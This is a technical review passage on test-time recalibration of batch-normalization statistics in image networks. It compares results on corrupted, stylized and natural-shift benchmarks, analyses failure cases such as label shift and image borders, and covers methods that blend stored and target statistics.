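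A similar effect appeared in a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. Multiplying the stored statistics in the first six blocks by random factors reduced accuracy, and the drop became sharp as the factors grew more extreme. Accuracy fell less in a network with one group-normalization layer per block. None of these experiments used corrupted images, so they show how errors spread but not how much of the accuracy loss on ImageNet-C this causes.

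Nado and colleagues tested a ResNet-20 on the corrupted images of CIFAR-10-C, using target statistics in the last normalization layer and stored statistics in all the others. Performance was noticeably worse than with stored statistics throughout. They conclude that correcting one layer at the end cannot make up for the mismatch accumulated before it. That would explain a small gain, but not a loss. A ResNet adds the output of a normalization layer to a signal that bypasses the layer, and changing only one of them may have upset their balance.

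A second version of the network had only one normalization layer, just before the final classifier. Recalibrating this layer kept most of the gain in calibration. The network had trained without normalization in its earlier layers, which may be why a single correction worked so much better.

### Local image statistics

According to Burns and Steinhardt, the mismatch that recalibration can correct comes mainly from changes in the images' texture, color and other local properties.

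Suppose green is evidence for a frog, and then every image becomes greener. A moderately green image is no longer evidence for a frog, but a very green one still is. Subtracting the new mean accounts for this shift. Similarly, if blur weakens the response of a channel that detects edges, dividing by the smaller standard deviation scales the remaining response back up to the range the next layer was trained on. It can't restore detail that the blur removed.

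Networks trained on ImageNet rely heavily on texture, so their channels presumably respond to texture more than to overall shape. *Demystifying Neural Style Transfer* (2017), which shares four of AdaBN's five authors, reported that matching batch-normalization statistics between two images can transfer the style of one to the other. Burns and Steinhardt therefore interpret recalibration as a kind of style transfer from the target back to the source. They predict large gains when style or texture changes, and little effect when the change is more abstract.

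To test this, they recomputed the statistics on all the target images, separately for each corruption and severity. The ImageNet tests used a standard ResNet-50. The tests on CIFAR-10 and on TinyImageNet, a reduced version of ImageNet, used a WideResNet. All figures, including the expected calibration error (ECE), are percentages:

| Target images | Accuracy, stored | Accuracy, recalibrated | ECE, stored | ECE, recalibrated |
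|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 21.5 | 11.3 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 25.0 | 15.2 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 30.9 | 12.9 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 10.6 | 10.3 |

Burns and Steinhardt emphasize the relative gains in accuracy, 23 percent on ImageNet-C and 43 percent on Stylized ImageNet. Accuracy falls slightly on ImageNet-v2, whose photographs should have much the same local properties as the originals. Calibration improves greatly on the first four datasets but hardly at all on ImageNet-v2.

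The relative figures overstate the case. Measured against the network's 76.1 percent accuracy on clean ImageNet images, recalibration recovered 23 percent of the lost accuracy on ImageNet-C but less than 5 percent on Stylized ImageNet. If recalibration worked mainly by reversing changes of style, accuracy should have improved more on Stylized ImageNet, which changes style most. The gain may have been small partly because textures and styles vary from image to image in that dataset, and a single mean and variance for each channel cannot reverse a different change in each one.

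When Schneider and colleagues mixed the corruptions in a control experiment, almost all of the gain disappeared, even though the mixed images still differed from clean ones mainly in their local properties. This also suggests that the correction works only when a local change affects most of the images in a similar way, as the condition on $a$ and $b$ requires.

ImageNet-v2 differs from ImageNet-C in both the kind of change and how uniform it is, so comparing them can't show that the change has to be local for recomputation to help. Rotating every image by the same angle could separate the two factors, because it changes the arrangement of objects while keeping the shift uniform. A small gain from recomputing the statistics on the rotated images would support the local explanation more directly.

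### Equal statistics, different classes

Even a perfect match in overall statistics need not help a classifier. Suppose cats average −0.8 in a channel and dogs average +0.8, in equal numbers, with a standard deviation of 0.6 within each class. The overall mean is 0 and the overall variance is 1. Now add the noise with a variance of 3 and classify each image by whether its activation is above zero:

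| Images and statistics | Overall variance | Class averages | Standard deviation within a class | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, stored | 1 | ±0.80 | 0.60 | 91% |
| Noisy, stored | 4 | ±0.80 | 1.83 | 67% |
| Noisy, target | 1 | ±0.40 | 0.92 | 67% |

Recalibration restores the overall mean and variance exactly, but the two classes overlap as much as before. Accuracy at this threshold doesn't change, because halving every activation leaves its sign the same. Any benefit must come from later layers that respond to the size of the activations. When the corruption is lower contrast, however, recalibration returns every activation to its original value, which also restores the distribution of each class.

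In a worse case, the shift would swap the cats' and dogs' activations, so that cats averaged +0.8 and dogs −0.8. The overall statistics would be the same as on the source, so recalibration would change nothing, and the classifier would be wrong on 91 percent of images. A complete swap is unlikely, but the example shows that the overall distribution does not determine which activations belong to which class.

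Researchers often justify matching distributions with a theoretical limit on the target error. For a classifier $h$, the limit is

$$e_t(h)\le e_s(h)+\lambda+\big|e_t(h,h^*)-e_s(h,h^*)\big|$$

where $e_s$ and $e_t$ are errors on the source and target, $h^*$ is the single classifier with the lowest combined error on both, and $\lambda$ is that combined error. The terms with two classifiers give how often they disagree. Methods that match distributions try to reduce the last term, but $\lambda$ depends on the target labels, which they don't have.

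Burns and Steinhardt point out that the bound can be uninformative even when $\lambda$ is zero. In that case $h^*$ makes no mistakes, so disagreeing with it means being wrong. The bound then becomes $e_t(h)\le e_s(h)+|e_t(h)-e_s(h)|$, which is true of any two numbers and so doesn't guarantee that the target error is low.

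## Natural shifts, where gains are small or negative (2020–2021 and after)

In ImageNet-C, every image in a batch has the same kind of corruption, which suits recalibration. Natural shifts come from how people collect real data and seldom change all images in the same way. Researchers tested recalibration on several such datasets in 2020 and 2021. It improved accuracy on drawings and other artworks, helped a little with objects in unusual settings, and lowered accuracy on new photographs that resembled the originals.

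### Results on five collections

Two of the collections appeared in earlier sections. ImageNet-v2 contains new photographs, and Stylized ImageNet contains repainted ones, which are synthetic but vary from image to image, as natural shifts often do. The other three collections share some of ImageNet's classes, so an ordinary ImageNet network can classify them without more training. ImageNet-A contains unaltered photographs chosen because a ResNet-50 misclassifies them. ObjectNet has 50,000 photographs of everyday objects, often at odd angles or in unexpected places, and 109 of its 313 classes clearly match an ImageNet class. ImageNet-R has 30,000 artistic renditions of 200 ImageNet classes, including cartoons and sketches.

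Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Target images | Tested by | Stored statistics | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet-v2 | Nado and colleagues | 62.02 | 58.32 |
| ImageNet-v2 | Burns and Steinhardt | 63.2 | 60.9 |
| ImageNet-A | Nado and colleagues | 1.80 | 1.87 |
| ObjectNet | Schneider and colleagues | 21.8 | 24.0 |
| ImageNet-R | Schneider and colleagues | 36.2 | 40.1 |
| Stylized ImageNet | Burns and Steinhardt | 7.1 | 10.2 |

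Schneider and colleagues report error rates, which fell from 78.2 to 76.0 percent on ObjectNet and from 63.8 to 59.9 percent on ImageNet-R. The table converts these to accuracy. All the networks are ResNet-50s except the one for ImageNet-A, which is a DenseNet-121.

With its stored statistics, ResNet-50 is 13 points less accurate on ImageNet-v2 than on ImageNet. Schneider and colleagues could not reduce this loss by recalibrating. As they enlarged the batch, the error with target statistics approached the error with stored statistics. They took this as further evidence that the two datasets follow the same distribution, but it only suggests that the means and variances agree. The 13-point drop must have another cause that recalibration can't correct, such as a larger share of difficult pictures.

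The two groups that measured a loss on ImageNet-v2 computed the statistics differently. Nado and colleagues used the batch being predicted and measured a loss of 3.7 points, while Burns and Steinhardt used the whole dataset and measured a loss of 2.3. Sampling error in the smaller batches may explain the larger loss.

On ImageNet-A, the gain of 0.07 points amounts to a handful of images, and Schneider and colleagues found that the error stayed above 99 percent. The selection of the images alone could produce such a small gain. They were chosen because a network with stored statistics misclassified them, so almost any change to that network would correct a few.

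Recalibration changed the DenseNet's confidence more than its accuracy. Its expected calibration error fell from 0.407 to 0.290. Since nearly every prediction was wrong, this means that its average confidence fell from about 43 to about 31 percent, which was still far too high.

### Why drawings gain and new photographs do not

Schneider and colleagues conclude that recalibration helps only when a shift is systematic across many images. Drawings often have flat areas of color, plain backgrounds and hard outlines, which can move a channel's mean in the same direction in most images. Recalibration can remove this shared shift. ObjectNet images may show a chair lying on its side or a hammer on a bed, and these unusual angles and backgrounds don't move every image's activations in the same way. A network trained on few images of chairs from below also needs different weights to recognize them.

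The explanation based on local image statistics also predicts this, because renditions change texture and color. As with ImageNet-C, a comparison with ImageNet-v2 can't distinguish between the two explanations, because the more uniform shift is also the one that changes local image statistics more.

The gain on ImageNet-R is still modest. Recalibration adds only 3.9 points to ResNet-50's accuracy on ImageNet-R, compared with 11.5 on ImageNet-C, although the starting accuracies are similar (36.2 and 39.2 percent). Cartoons and pencil sketches differ from photographs in different ways, and a single mean and variance per channel can correct only the differences they share.

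Target statistics alone beat the stored ones with about eight images on ImageNet-C, but only with more than 32 on ImageNet-R and more than 64 on ObjectNet. This is consistent with the stored statistics fitting ImageNet-R and ObjectNet better to begin with, since the errors from a small sample would then outweigh the benefit until the batch is larger.

With batches of 2,048, recalibration lowered the ImageNet-R error of all eight networks that Schneider and colleagues tried, by 1.8 to 5.3 points. The evidence is mixed on whether it mainly reverses changes of style. If it does, networks trained on stylized images should gain less, because that training should make them less dependent on style. The network trained on Stylized ImageNet gained slightly more than the ordinary one (4.4 points against 3.9), but a network trained on both stylized images and noise gained only 1.8.

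Natural shifts can also be fairly uniform. When tissue slides come from another hospital, as in the Camelyon17 dataset, different stains and scanners can change most of the images in a similar way. The gain from recomputing the statistics therefore depends less on whether a shift is natural than on how much of it is common to the images.

### When class frequencies change

Burns and Steinhardt looked for cases where recalibration does harm and gave a small calculation for each. The first case is label shift. Suppose two equally common classes have mean activations of −2 and +2 in a channel, each with a standard deviation of 1. A classifier that uses the sign of the activation is right 97.7 percent of the time.

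If the first class instead makes up seven eighths of the target, the overall mean becomes −1.5, and subtracting it moves the first class's average from −2 to −0.5. Almost a third of that class is then on the wrong side of zero, so accuracy falls to 73 percent. Dividing by a new standard deviation doesn't help, since it leaves every sign the same. With the stored statistics, accuracy would have stayed at 97.7 percent.

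They then recalibrated a network on only some classes of CIFAR-10-C, while still allowing it to predict any of the ten. Accuracy was 72.3 percent with the stored statistics and 83.6 percent with recalibration on all ten classes. It fell as they removed classes, dropping below 50 percent with a single class. Leaving the last 16 of the 37 normalization layers unchanged prevented most of this loss.

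Recalibration can be better than doing nothing even under label shift. In Du and colleagues' muscle-signal experiment, reattaching the electrodes changed the signals so much that an unbalanced correction was better than none. In the two-class calculation, there is no such change to correct, so recalibration can only do harm.

ImageNet-R also has a label shift, because it contains only 200 of ImageNet's 1,000 classes. The accuracy gain on ImageNet-R may therefore understate how well recalibration corrects the change from photographs to artworks. Recalibrating on ordinary photographs of the same 200 classes would show how much the label shift lowers accuracy.

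### When only part of the image changes

Recalibration can fail even when the shift is the same in every image. Batch normalization pools all positions in a channel's grid, so it applies the same correction to the center of an image as to its edges. Burns and Steinhardt illustrate this failure using a channel with only two positions.

The first position contains the object. Its activation $x_1$ averages 2 for one class and 6 for the other, with a standard deviation of 1. The second position contains background, and its activation $x_2$ averages 4 for both classes. A classifier that predicts the second class whenever $x_1$ is above 4 is right 97.7 percent of the time.

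Suppose a black border now sets $x_2$ to 0 in every image. The classifier ignores $x_2$, so its accuracy doesn't change. But the channel's mean over both positions falls from 4 to 2. Recalibration matches the source mean and standard deviation by computing

$$\tilde{x}_1=\frac{\sigma_s}{\sigma_t}(x_1-2)+4$$

This value exceeds 4 whenever $x_1$ exceeds 2, whatever the standard deviations are. The first class has an average of exactly 2, so the classifier now gets half of it wrong, and overall accuracy falls to 75 percent.

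For a test on real images, they blacked out a border a quarter of the image wide on each side, which left only the central 25 percent of the area visible. Accuracy, in percent, was:

| Target images | Stored statistics | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 with a border | 65.0 | 52.5 |
| TinyImageNet with a border | 22.6 | 11.8 |

The border itself causes most of the accuracy loss on CIFAR-10, where accuracy without it is 94.8 percent. Recalibration then lowers accuracy by another 12.5 points, and on TinyImageNet it nearly halves the remaining accuracy. In the first normalization layer, the border had lower activations than a normal image, so matching the mean shifted the activations in the center away from their proper values. In an example from the 21st layer, the border had higher activations, and those in the center shifted in the opposite direction.

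Adding the border leaves the class frequencies unchanged and seldom changes the correct label. The test is therefore close to the usual definition of covariate shift without label shift, but recalibration still fails. Similar borders occur in practice, such as the black bars above and below the picture in some widescreen films.

### When a class contains a different mix of examples

The third problem arises when class frequencies stay the same but the examples within a class change. Maharana and colleagues give the example of a "car" class that is mostly sedans in training and mostly trucks in deployment.

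Burns and Steinhardt consider a class with two types of example, which average −9 and −1 in a channel, each with a standard deviation of 1. The classifier assigns negative activations to this class. In the source, the two types are equally common. In the target, the first type makes up three quarters. For simplicity, they normalize this class on its own:

| Data and statistics | Average of the first type | Average of the second type | Error on the class |
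|---|---|---|---|
| Source, stored | −9 | −1 | 8% |
| Target, stored | −9 | −1 | 4% |
| Target, recalibrated | −7.3 | +1.9 | 24% |

The target contains more of the type that lies far from the boundary, so it is easier than the source, and the error with the stored statistics falls by half. Neither type has changed, but the new mix moves the class's mean from −5 to −7 and its variance from 17 to 13. Recalibration reverses both changes, which pushes most of the type near the boundary across it.

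### The loss on unshifted images

The same mechanism helps explain why recalibration can lower accuracy when there is no shift between the original training and test images. Practitioners commonly vary images at random during training, which is called data augmentation. For CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, Burns and Steinhardt added a margin of black pixels to each image, cropped it at a random position, and sometimes flipped it. Many training images therefore had a black strip along an edge that the test images lacked.

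In one first-layer filter, these strips produced a narrow peak of activations around 0.5. The peak disappeared on the test image, which lowered the filter's mean. Recalibration then raised all the other activations to restore the mean, although they had been correct.

As a remedy, they computed the target statistics on augmented copies of the target images, then classified the original images with those statistics. Accuracy, in percent, was:

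| Target images | Stored statistics | Recalibrated, original images | Recalibrated, augmented images |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.8 | 92.8 | 94.8 |
| TinyImageNet | 63.8 | 60.3 | 64.0 |
| ImageNet | 76.1 | 75.6 | 76.0 |
| ImageNet-v2 | 63.2 | 60.9 | 63.8 |
| CIFAR-10-C | 72.3 | 83.6 | 86.7 |
| TinyImageNet-C | 24.7 | 40.1 | 41.8 |
| ImageNet-C | 38.1 | 46.9 | 43.3 |
| Stylized ImageNet | 7.1 | 10.2 | 8.4 |

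The fix removed nearly all of the loss on the three unshifted datasets. Wu and Johnson suspected a similar cause for the small loss they found on ImageNet's validation images.

With augmentation, recalibration gained 0.6 points on ImageNet-v2 instead of losing 2.3. This suggests that recalibration need not hurt on new photographs but has little to correct there. Augmentation may not be the whole explanation, though, because the mismatch caused a loss of only half a point on ImageNet, and it isn't clear why the loss would be more than two points on such similar photographs.

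The remedy, computing the statistics on augmented images, reduced the gain by 3.6 points on ImageNet-C and 1.8 points on Stylized ImageNet. This is possibly because ImageNet augmentation usually enlarges a random part of each picture, which smooths its noise and changes its texture, so the statistics no longer match the images the network classifies. Augmentation also requires a separate pass to compute the statistics, whereas prediction-time batch normalization computes them while making predictions.

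### Two results on mixed corruptions

When batches mixed many corruptions, one group found almost no gain from recalibration, while another still found one. Their experiments compare as follows:

| | Schneider and colleagues | Nado and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Images | ImageNet-C | CIFAR-10-C and ImageNet-C |
| Mixture | Corruptions and severities shuffled together | 5 or 19 corruption types |
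| Main measure | Classification error | Calibration error |
| Result | Error fell from 61.1 to 60.9 percent | Recalibration still better than stored statistics |

A simple example shows why the benefit shrinks when the target mixes corruptions. Suppose a channel has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 on clean images. Half of the target images have a corruption that halves every activation, and the rest have one that doubles it. The pooled standard deviation is about 1.46. Dividing by it moves the standard deviation of the doubled activations from 2 to 1.37, closer to the training value of 1, but moves that of the halved activations from 0.5 to 0.34, further from it. Accuracy may therefore rise on the images with doubled activations and fall on those with halved activations.

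The two results may be compatible because they use different measures. In the example, recalibration makes activations smaller overall, which tends to lower the network's confidence. If the network is overconfident, its calibration can improve even if it makes no more correct predictions, as it did on ImageNet-v2.

The experiments also differ in that Nado and colleagues always used batches of 500 and included CIFAR-10-C, where recalibration brings large gains on single corruptions. Some corruptions, such as several kinds of noise, change the statistics in the same direction, so a mixture can retain a small common shift. Measuring both error and calibration on the same shuffled images would show how much each difference matters.

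*Adapt in the Wild* (2025) identifies the same weakness in later methods that build on target statistics. It argues that each distribution ideally needs its own mean and variance, so using a single estimate for several distributions limits performance. It also reports that adaptation becomes unstable under mixed shifts, small batches and uneven class frequencies. A stream of photographs from many users could easily combine all three.

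### Networks with large-scale pretraining

On ImageNet-C, recalibration brought almost no gain, or a small loss, for networks trained on hundreds of millions of extra images or more. The cause could be their stored statistics or their learned weights.

Nado and colleagues favor the stored statistics. This is plausible for Noisy Student, whose training combined the extra images with ImageNet. It is less convincing for the ResNeXt networks pretrained on Instagram images, because their training ended with ImageNet photographs. Earlier batches soon have little weight in a moving average, so these networks' stored statistics should describe ImageNet, unless the statistics were frozen during the last stage.

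For the Instagram networks, the learned weights are therefore a more likely explanation. If their filters respond less to noise and blur, a corrupted image changes the means and variances less, and there is less to correct. Schneider and colleagues also suggest that large-scale pretraining removes at least part of the mismatch in means and variances. One could test this with the distance they used to compare source and target statistics. If the weights are responsible, the distance between the statistics of clean and corrupted images should be much smaller in the pretrained networks than in the ordinary one.

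Such a measurement needs no labels, so an operator could make it before deciding whether to recalibrate. A small distance would suggest keeping the stored statistics, but a large one would be harder to interpret, because label shift or a black border can also cause it.

### Natural shifts in 2025 and 2026

Newer adaptation methods can also raise accuracy on renditions, but not on new photographs. *Tempora* (Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo, 2026) compared methods on accuracy and speed. An unadapted ResNet-50 classified 36.2 percent of ImageNet-R and 63.2 percent of ImageNet-v2 correctly. The best method reached 46.0 percent on ImageNet-R, but none exceeded 63.2 percent on ImageNet-v2.

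Many of these methods train some of the network's weights on the target images, so the lack of improvement on ImageNet-v2 isn't specific to recalibration. On ImageNet-R, training does seem to improve accuracy more than recalibration alone. Recalibration gained 3.9 points there in the 2020 experiments, which started from the same unadapted accuracy. That is about 40 percent of the best gain in the newer comparison, a smaller share than on the corruption benchmarks.

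Sreeram and colleagues also consider systems that lose a batch whenever adaptation takes too long. If such a system processes a share $\alpha$ of the batches, its accuracy on them must exceed $a_0/\alpha$ to beat an unadapted network that has accuracy $a_0$ and loses none. On ImageNet-v2, a method that loses one batch in ten would need more than 70.2 percent accuracy on the rest. Recalibration is one of the fastest methods, but even a small delay isn't worthwhile when accuracy doesn't improve.

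Street scenes offer a natural counterpart to the synthetic weather in ImageNet-C. Maharana and colleagues collect results for a segmentation network that trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes in ordinary conditions, and then adapted to ACDC, which has real fog, night, rain and snow. The scores are mean intersection over union, in percent:

| Condition | Stored statistics | Recalibrated |
|---|---|---|
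| Fog | 69.2 | 68.5 |
| Night | 40.3 | 38.2 |
| Rain | 59.8 | 58.5 |
| Snow | 57.5 | 55.8 |
| Average | 56.7 | 55.3 |

This result is weak evidence about real weather. Maharana and colleagues attribute the loss to the network, SegFormer, which they describe as using layer normalization instead of batch normalization. But if the network had no batch-normalization layers, recalibration would leave its predictions unchanged. The loss may come from a batch-normalization layer elsewhere in the network, or from differences between the experiments behind the published figures. A convolutional network with batch normalization throughout would be a better test.

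Researchers now often study difficult shifts on networks without batch normalization. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) tests networks with group or layer normalization under mixed corruptions, changing class frequencies and single-image adaptation. It also includes ImageNet-R and Waterbirds, a dataset in which the background can cause a classifier to misidentify the bird. Much of the direct evidence on recalibration for natural photographs still comes from the ResNet-50 experiments of 2020 and 2021.

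## Blending stored and target statistics (2020–2024)

The stored statistics describe the source data, so they are wrong for a target that differs from it, but statistics from a handful of target images contain large sampling errors. A weighted average of the two can be more accurate than either. Schneider and colleagues used this blend in 2020 for small batches of corrupted images. Later methods differ mainly in how they set the weights.

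### Imaginary source samples

Suppose the stored statistics count for $N$ imaginary source images and the batch contains $n$ real target images. The target weight $w$ is the batch's share of the total:

$$w=\frac{n}{N+n}, \qquad \bar\mu=(1-w)\,\mu_s+w\,\mu_t, \qquad \bar\sigma^2=(1-w)\,\sigma_s^2+w\,\sigma_t^2$$

The number $N$ is the prior strength. At $N=0$ the layer uses target statistics alone, and as $N$ grows the blend approaches the stored statistics. For a fixed $N$, the target statistics receive more weight as the batch grows. With $N=16$, their weight is 0.06 for a batch of one image, 0.5 for 16 images and 0.9 for 144.

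The channel from the first section has a stored mean of 0 and variance of 1, and a target mean of 2 and variance of 4. With $n=8$ and $N=16$, the target weight is one third. The blended mean is 0.667 and the blended variance is 2.0, so an activation of 4 becomes (4 − 0.667)/√2, or 2.36. The stored statistics alone would give 4, and the target statistics alone would give 1, which is the correct value if a new camera caused the whole shift. In that case, the blend removes a little over half of the error with a third of the weight on the target. This assumes that the eight images give the exact target mean and variance, but estimates from a real batch would be somewhat off.

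### The variance of a true mixture

Actually pooling 16 source values with 8 target values would give a variance larger than 2.0, because the two groups have different means. AutoDIAL's variance formula adds the term $w(1-w)(\mu_t-\mu_s)^2$ to account for this difference. In the example, the term is 2/9 × 4 = 0.89, which raises the variance to 2.89.

Kang, Kim and colleagues, in *MemBN*, include the same term in a 2024 method that keeps a memory of recent batches. Schneider and colleagues leave it out, as do Mirza, Micorek and colleagues, in *The Norm Must Go On*, a 2022 method that updates the statistics after every image. You, Li and Zhao (2021), in *Test-Time Batch Statistics Calibration for Covariate Shift*, average the standard deviations instead of the variances. With the same target weight of one third, the three rules give:

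| What the method computes | Resulting variance | An activation of 4 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the standard deviations | 1.78 | 2.50 |
| Average of the variances | 2.00 | 2.36 |
| Variance of the mixture | 2.89 | 1.96 |

The extra term isn't always an improvement. If source and target both had a variance of 1 and their means were 2 apart, averaging the variances would give the correct value of 1, while the mixture formula would give 1.89. The choice hardly matters for small shifts, because when the variances are equal and the means differ by a fifth of a standard deviation, the extra term adds at most 1 percent to the variance.

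### A bound on the error of the blend

To study the choice of $N$, Schneider and colleagues calculated how far the blend is likely to be from the true target statistics. For one channel, the squared Wasserstein distance is the squared error in the mean plus the squared error in the standard deviation. They assume that the $n$ target values are independent and follow a bell curve. With $d=\mu_t-\mu_s$, the expected squared distance then lies between $L$ and $U$:

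$$L=\left(\sigma_t-\sqrt{\frac{N\sigma_s^2+(n-1)\sigma_t^2}{N+n}}\right)^2+\frac{N^2d^2}{(N+n)^2}+\frac{n\,\sigma_t^2}{(N+n)^2}$$

$$U=L+\frac{(n-1)\,\sigma_t^5}{2(N+n)^2}\left(\frac{N\sigma_s^2+q\,\sigma_t^2}{N+n}\right)^{-3/2}$$

Here $q$, a low quantile of the chi-squared distribution with $n-1$ degrees of freedom, sets the confidence level of the upper bound. The first term of $L$ is the error in the spread, the second is the error from pulling the mean toward the source, and the third is the sampling error in the target mean.

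The two terms for the mean have a simple minimum. The derivative of their sum with respect to $N$ is

$$\frac{2n\,(Nd^2-\sigma_t^2)}{(N+n)^3}$$

which is zero at

$$N=\frac{\sigma_t^2}{d^2}$$

The best $N$ does not depend on the batch size $n$. It is 1 for a mean shift of one target standard deviation and 25 for a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation. At the best $N$, the two terms add up to $\sigma_t^2/(N+n)$, which is the error of a mean computed from $N+n$ real target samples. A stored mean that is wrong by a fifth of a standard deviation is therefore as useful as 25 target samples.

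In the worked example, the means differ by 2 and the target variance is 4, so the best value is $N=1$. With eight samples, the expected squared error of the mean is 0.50 for target statistics alone, 0.44 for $N=1$ and 1.83 for $N=16$. The example's blend, $N=16$, is far too close to the source for a shift of this size, but it still has a lower error than the stored mean, whose squared error is 4.

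### Prior strengths that worked on ImageNet-C

Schneider and colleagues recommend an $N$ between 8 and 128 for batches of fewer than 32 images. According to the formula, these values suit mean shifts between about 0.35 and 0.09 standard deviations. They also measured the mean corruption error (mCE) of a ResNet-50 for many combinations of $n$ and $N$, with $N$ doubling at each step:

| Images $n$ | mCE with $N=1$ | Best $N$ | mCE with best $N$ | Target weight $w$ |
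|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 117.8 | 16 | 71.4 | 0.06 |
| 4 | 81.1 | 16 | 67.5 | 0.20 |
| 8 | 71.6 | 32 | 65.0 | 0.20 |
| 16 | 66.8 | 32 | 63.3 | 0.33 |
| 32 | 64.5 | 64 | 62.2 | 0.33 |
| 64 | 63.3 | 128 | 61.7 | 0.33 |

Blending matters most for the smallest batches. Adapting to a single image with $N=1$ gives an mCE of 117.8, worse than AlexNet's 100. With $N=16$, adapting to a single image lowers the network's mCE from 76.7 to 71.4, more than a third of the gain from adapting to all 50,000 images. The exact value of $N$ is not critical, since $N=8$ and $N=32$ both give an mCE below 73.

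The best $N$ rises from 16 to 128 as the batch grows, although under the formula it should stay constant, possibly because the stored statistics do more than reduce sampling error. With 64 images and $N=128$, the mCE is 61.7, lower than the 62.2 that the network reached with the statistics of the entire target set. The difference is larger for a ResNet-50 trained on noise chosen to make it misclassify images, which reached 51.9 with the blend and 53.6 with statistics from 4,096 images. Sampling error cannot explain these results, because it is very small in the larger sets. Apparently the exact target statistics are not the best ones for the fixed weights.

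The bound cannot show this because it measures the distance to the exact target statistics, with those statistics taken as ideal. It also applies to each channel separately and does not account for how errors in early layers affect later ones. To connect the bound with accuracy, Schneider and colleagues assume that classification error increases linearly with the distance.

The best $N$ also depends on the assumption that samples are independent. If the many values an image supplies per channel carry as much information as four independent samples, the best $N$ is a quarter of what the formula gives when it counts each image once. This would make the preference for large $N$ in the table even harder to explain by sampling error. Images of the same kind of object raise the best $N$, since ten similar images contain less information about the target than ten different ones.

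### Fixed weights

α-BN, a method from You and colleagues, uses the same target weight for every batch size, 0.1 for classification and 0.3 for segmentation. With a fixed weight, the number of imaginary samples $N$ grows with the batch. A weight of 0.1 corresponds to $N=9$ for a single image and $N=576$ for a batch of 64. This makes sense only if stored statistics remain useful when sampling error is small, as they did on ImageNet-C.

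You and colleagues tested α-BN on benchmarks in which a network learns from several image collections and must classify another one. PACS, for example, consists of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. The accuracy of a ResNet-50, in percent, was:

| Benchmark | Stored statistics | Target statistics only | α-BN ($w=0.1$) |
|---|---|---|---|
| VLCS | 77.2 | 57.9 | 77.8 |
| PACS | 85.3 | 83.7 | 87.9 |
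| Office-Home | 66.5 | 63.9 | 68.4 |

Fully replacing the stored statistics with target statistics lowered accuracy on all three benchmarks, but blending in the target statistics with a small weight raised it. You et al. attribute the drop to a mismatch between the new statistics and the learned weights. In one experiment, they used target labels to train a new classifier on the network's features. It made fewer errors when the features were computed with target statistics than with stored ones. The target statistics had therefore preserved the information about the classes, but the original classifier could not fully use it.

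They also point to a t-SNE plot in which the clusters of each class look wider after replacement. This is weaker evidence, because t-SNE does not reliably preserve cluster size. Another possible cause is the problem from the RetinaNet experiment, which would arise here if the training batches mixed several source collections. Different class frequencies may also have contributed to the 19-point loss on VLCS.

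The largest gain came in segmentation. For a network trained on street scenes from the video game GTA5, α-BN with a target weight of 0.3 raised the mean intersection over union (mIoU) on real street scenes in Cityscapes from 28.4 to 43.9 percent. It added about 16 milliseconds of computation per image. For a network trained on SYNTHIA, another set of computer-generated streets, the score rose only from 26.7 to 28.7 percent.

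*SITA* (Khurana, Paul and colleagues, 2021) studies the case where a network receives one image at a time and must retain nothing from it when the next arrives. Its method, AugBN, computes the target statistics from the image and a few altered copies, such as rotated or mirrored versions. The original receives half of the weight and the copies share the other half. AugBN then blends the result with the stored statistics, using a target weight of 0.1 on ImageNet-C, 0.3 on CIFAR-10-C and 0.2 for segmentation. The paper's formula averages the variances, but its pseudocode averages the standard deviations.

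The table shows accuracy at the highest severity for the two corruption benchmarks and mIoU for segmentation, all in percent:

| Statistics | CIFAR-10-C | ImageNet-C | GTA5 → Cityscapes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored | 61.4 | 20.5 | 37.6 |
| From the single image only | 55.8 | 0.3 | 36.7 |
| Blend with $N=16$ | 65.1 | 24.5 | 40.4 |
| AugBN, fixed weight | 71.8 | 25.0 | 42.8 |
| AugBN, weight chosen for each image | 73.1 | 25.5 | 42.9 |

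On ImageNet-C, the simple blend with $N=16$ provides most of the gain, and the altered copies add little. AugBN does much better than the simple blend on CIFAR-10-C, but it also gives the target five times as much weight there (0.3 instead of 0.06), so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the copies.

Adapting to each image separately helps when the target contains many kinds of corruption. Khurana and colleagues tested Tent, which also trains the affine parameters, on batches of 32 CIFAR-10-C images. Its accuracy was 81.2 percent when they tested one corruption at a time and 67.6 percent when they mixed all 15. AugBN's accuracy was 71.8 percent in both cases, because its prediction for each image doesn't depend on the others.

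### A weight that decreases over a stream

Mirza and colleagues start from the stored statistics and update them after every target image, in a method called Dynamic Unsupervised Adaptation (DUA). For the $k$-th image, with mean $\mu_k$, the update is

$$\hat\mu_k=(1-m_k)\,\hat\mu_{k-1}+m_k\,\mu_k, \qquad m_k=0.1\times0.94^k+0.005$$

and the variance follows the same rule. Early images change the statistics quickly, and later ones make smaller corrections. A constant update share of 0.1 made the statistics fluctuate, while a very small one adapted too slowly.

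Multiplying the factors $1-m_k$ gives the share of the stored statistics that remains after $k$ images. Mirza and colleagues measured the error of a ResNet-26 on CIFAR-10-C at the highest severity, averaged over 300 random orders of the images:

| Target images seen | Stored share remaining | Error (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 49.2 |
| 5 | 63% | 36.4 |
| 25 | 25% | 28.3 |
| 100 | 12% | 27.2 |

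The constant of 0.005 makes the stored statistics' share of the weight shrink toward zero, so the estimate eventually describes roughly the last 200 images. Without the constant, the stored statistics would keep about 20 percent of the weight forever.

DUA's final error on this benchmark was 26.8 percent, compared with 32.9 percent for statistics recomputed on the whole test set. Most of this advantage seems to come from turning each image into a batch of 64 randomly cropped, flipped and rotated copies. Without these alterations, DUA's error was about 32.3 percent, nearly the same as for full recomputation. As with Burns and Steinhardt's augmented statistics, the advantage did not extend to ImageNet-C, where DUA reduced a ResNet-18's error from 86.2 to 78.2 percent and full recomputation reduced it to 77.3 percent.

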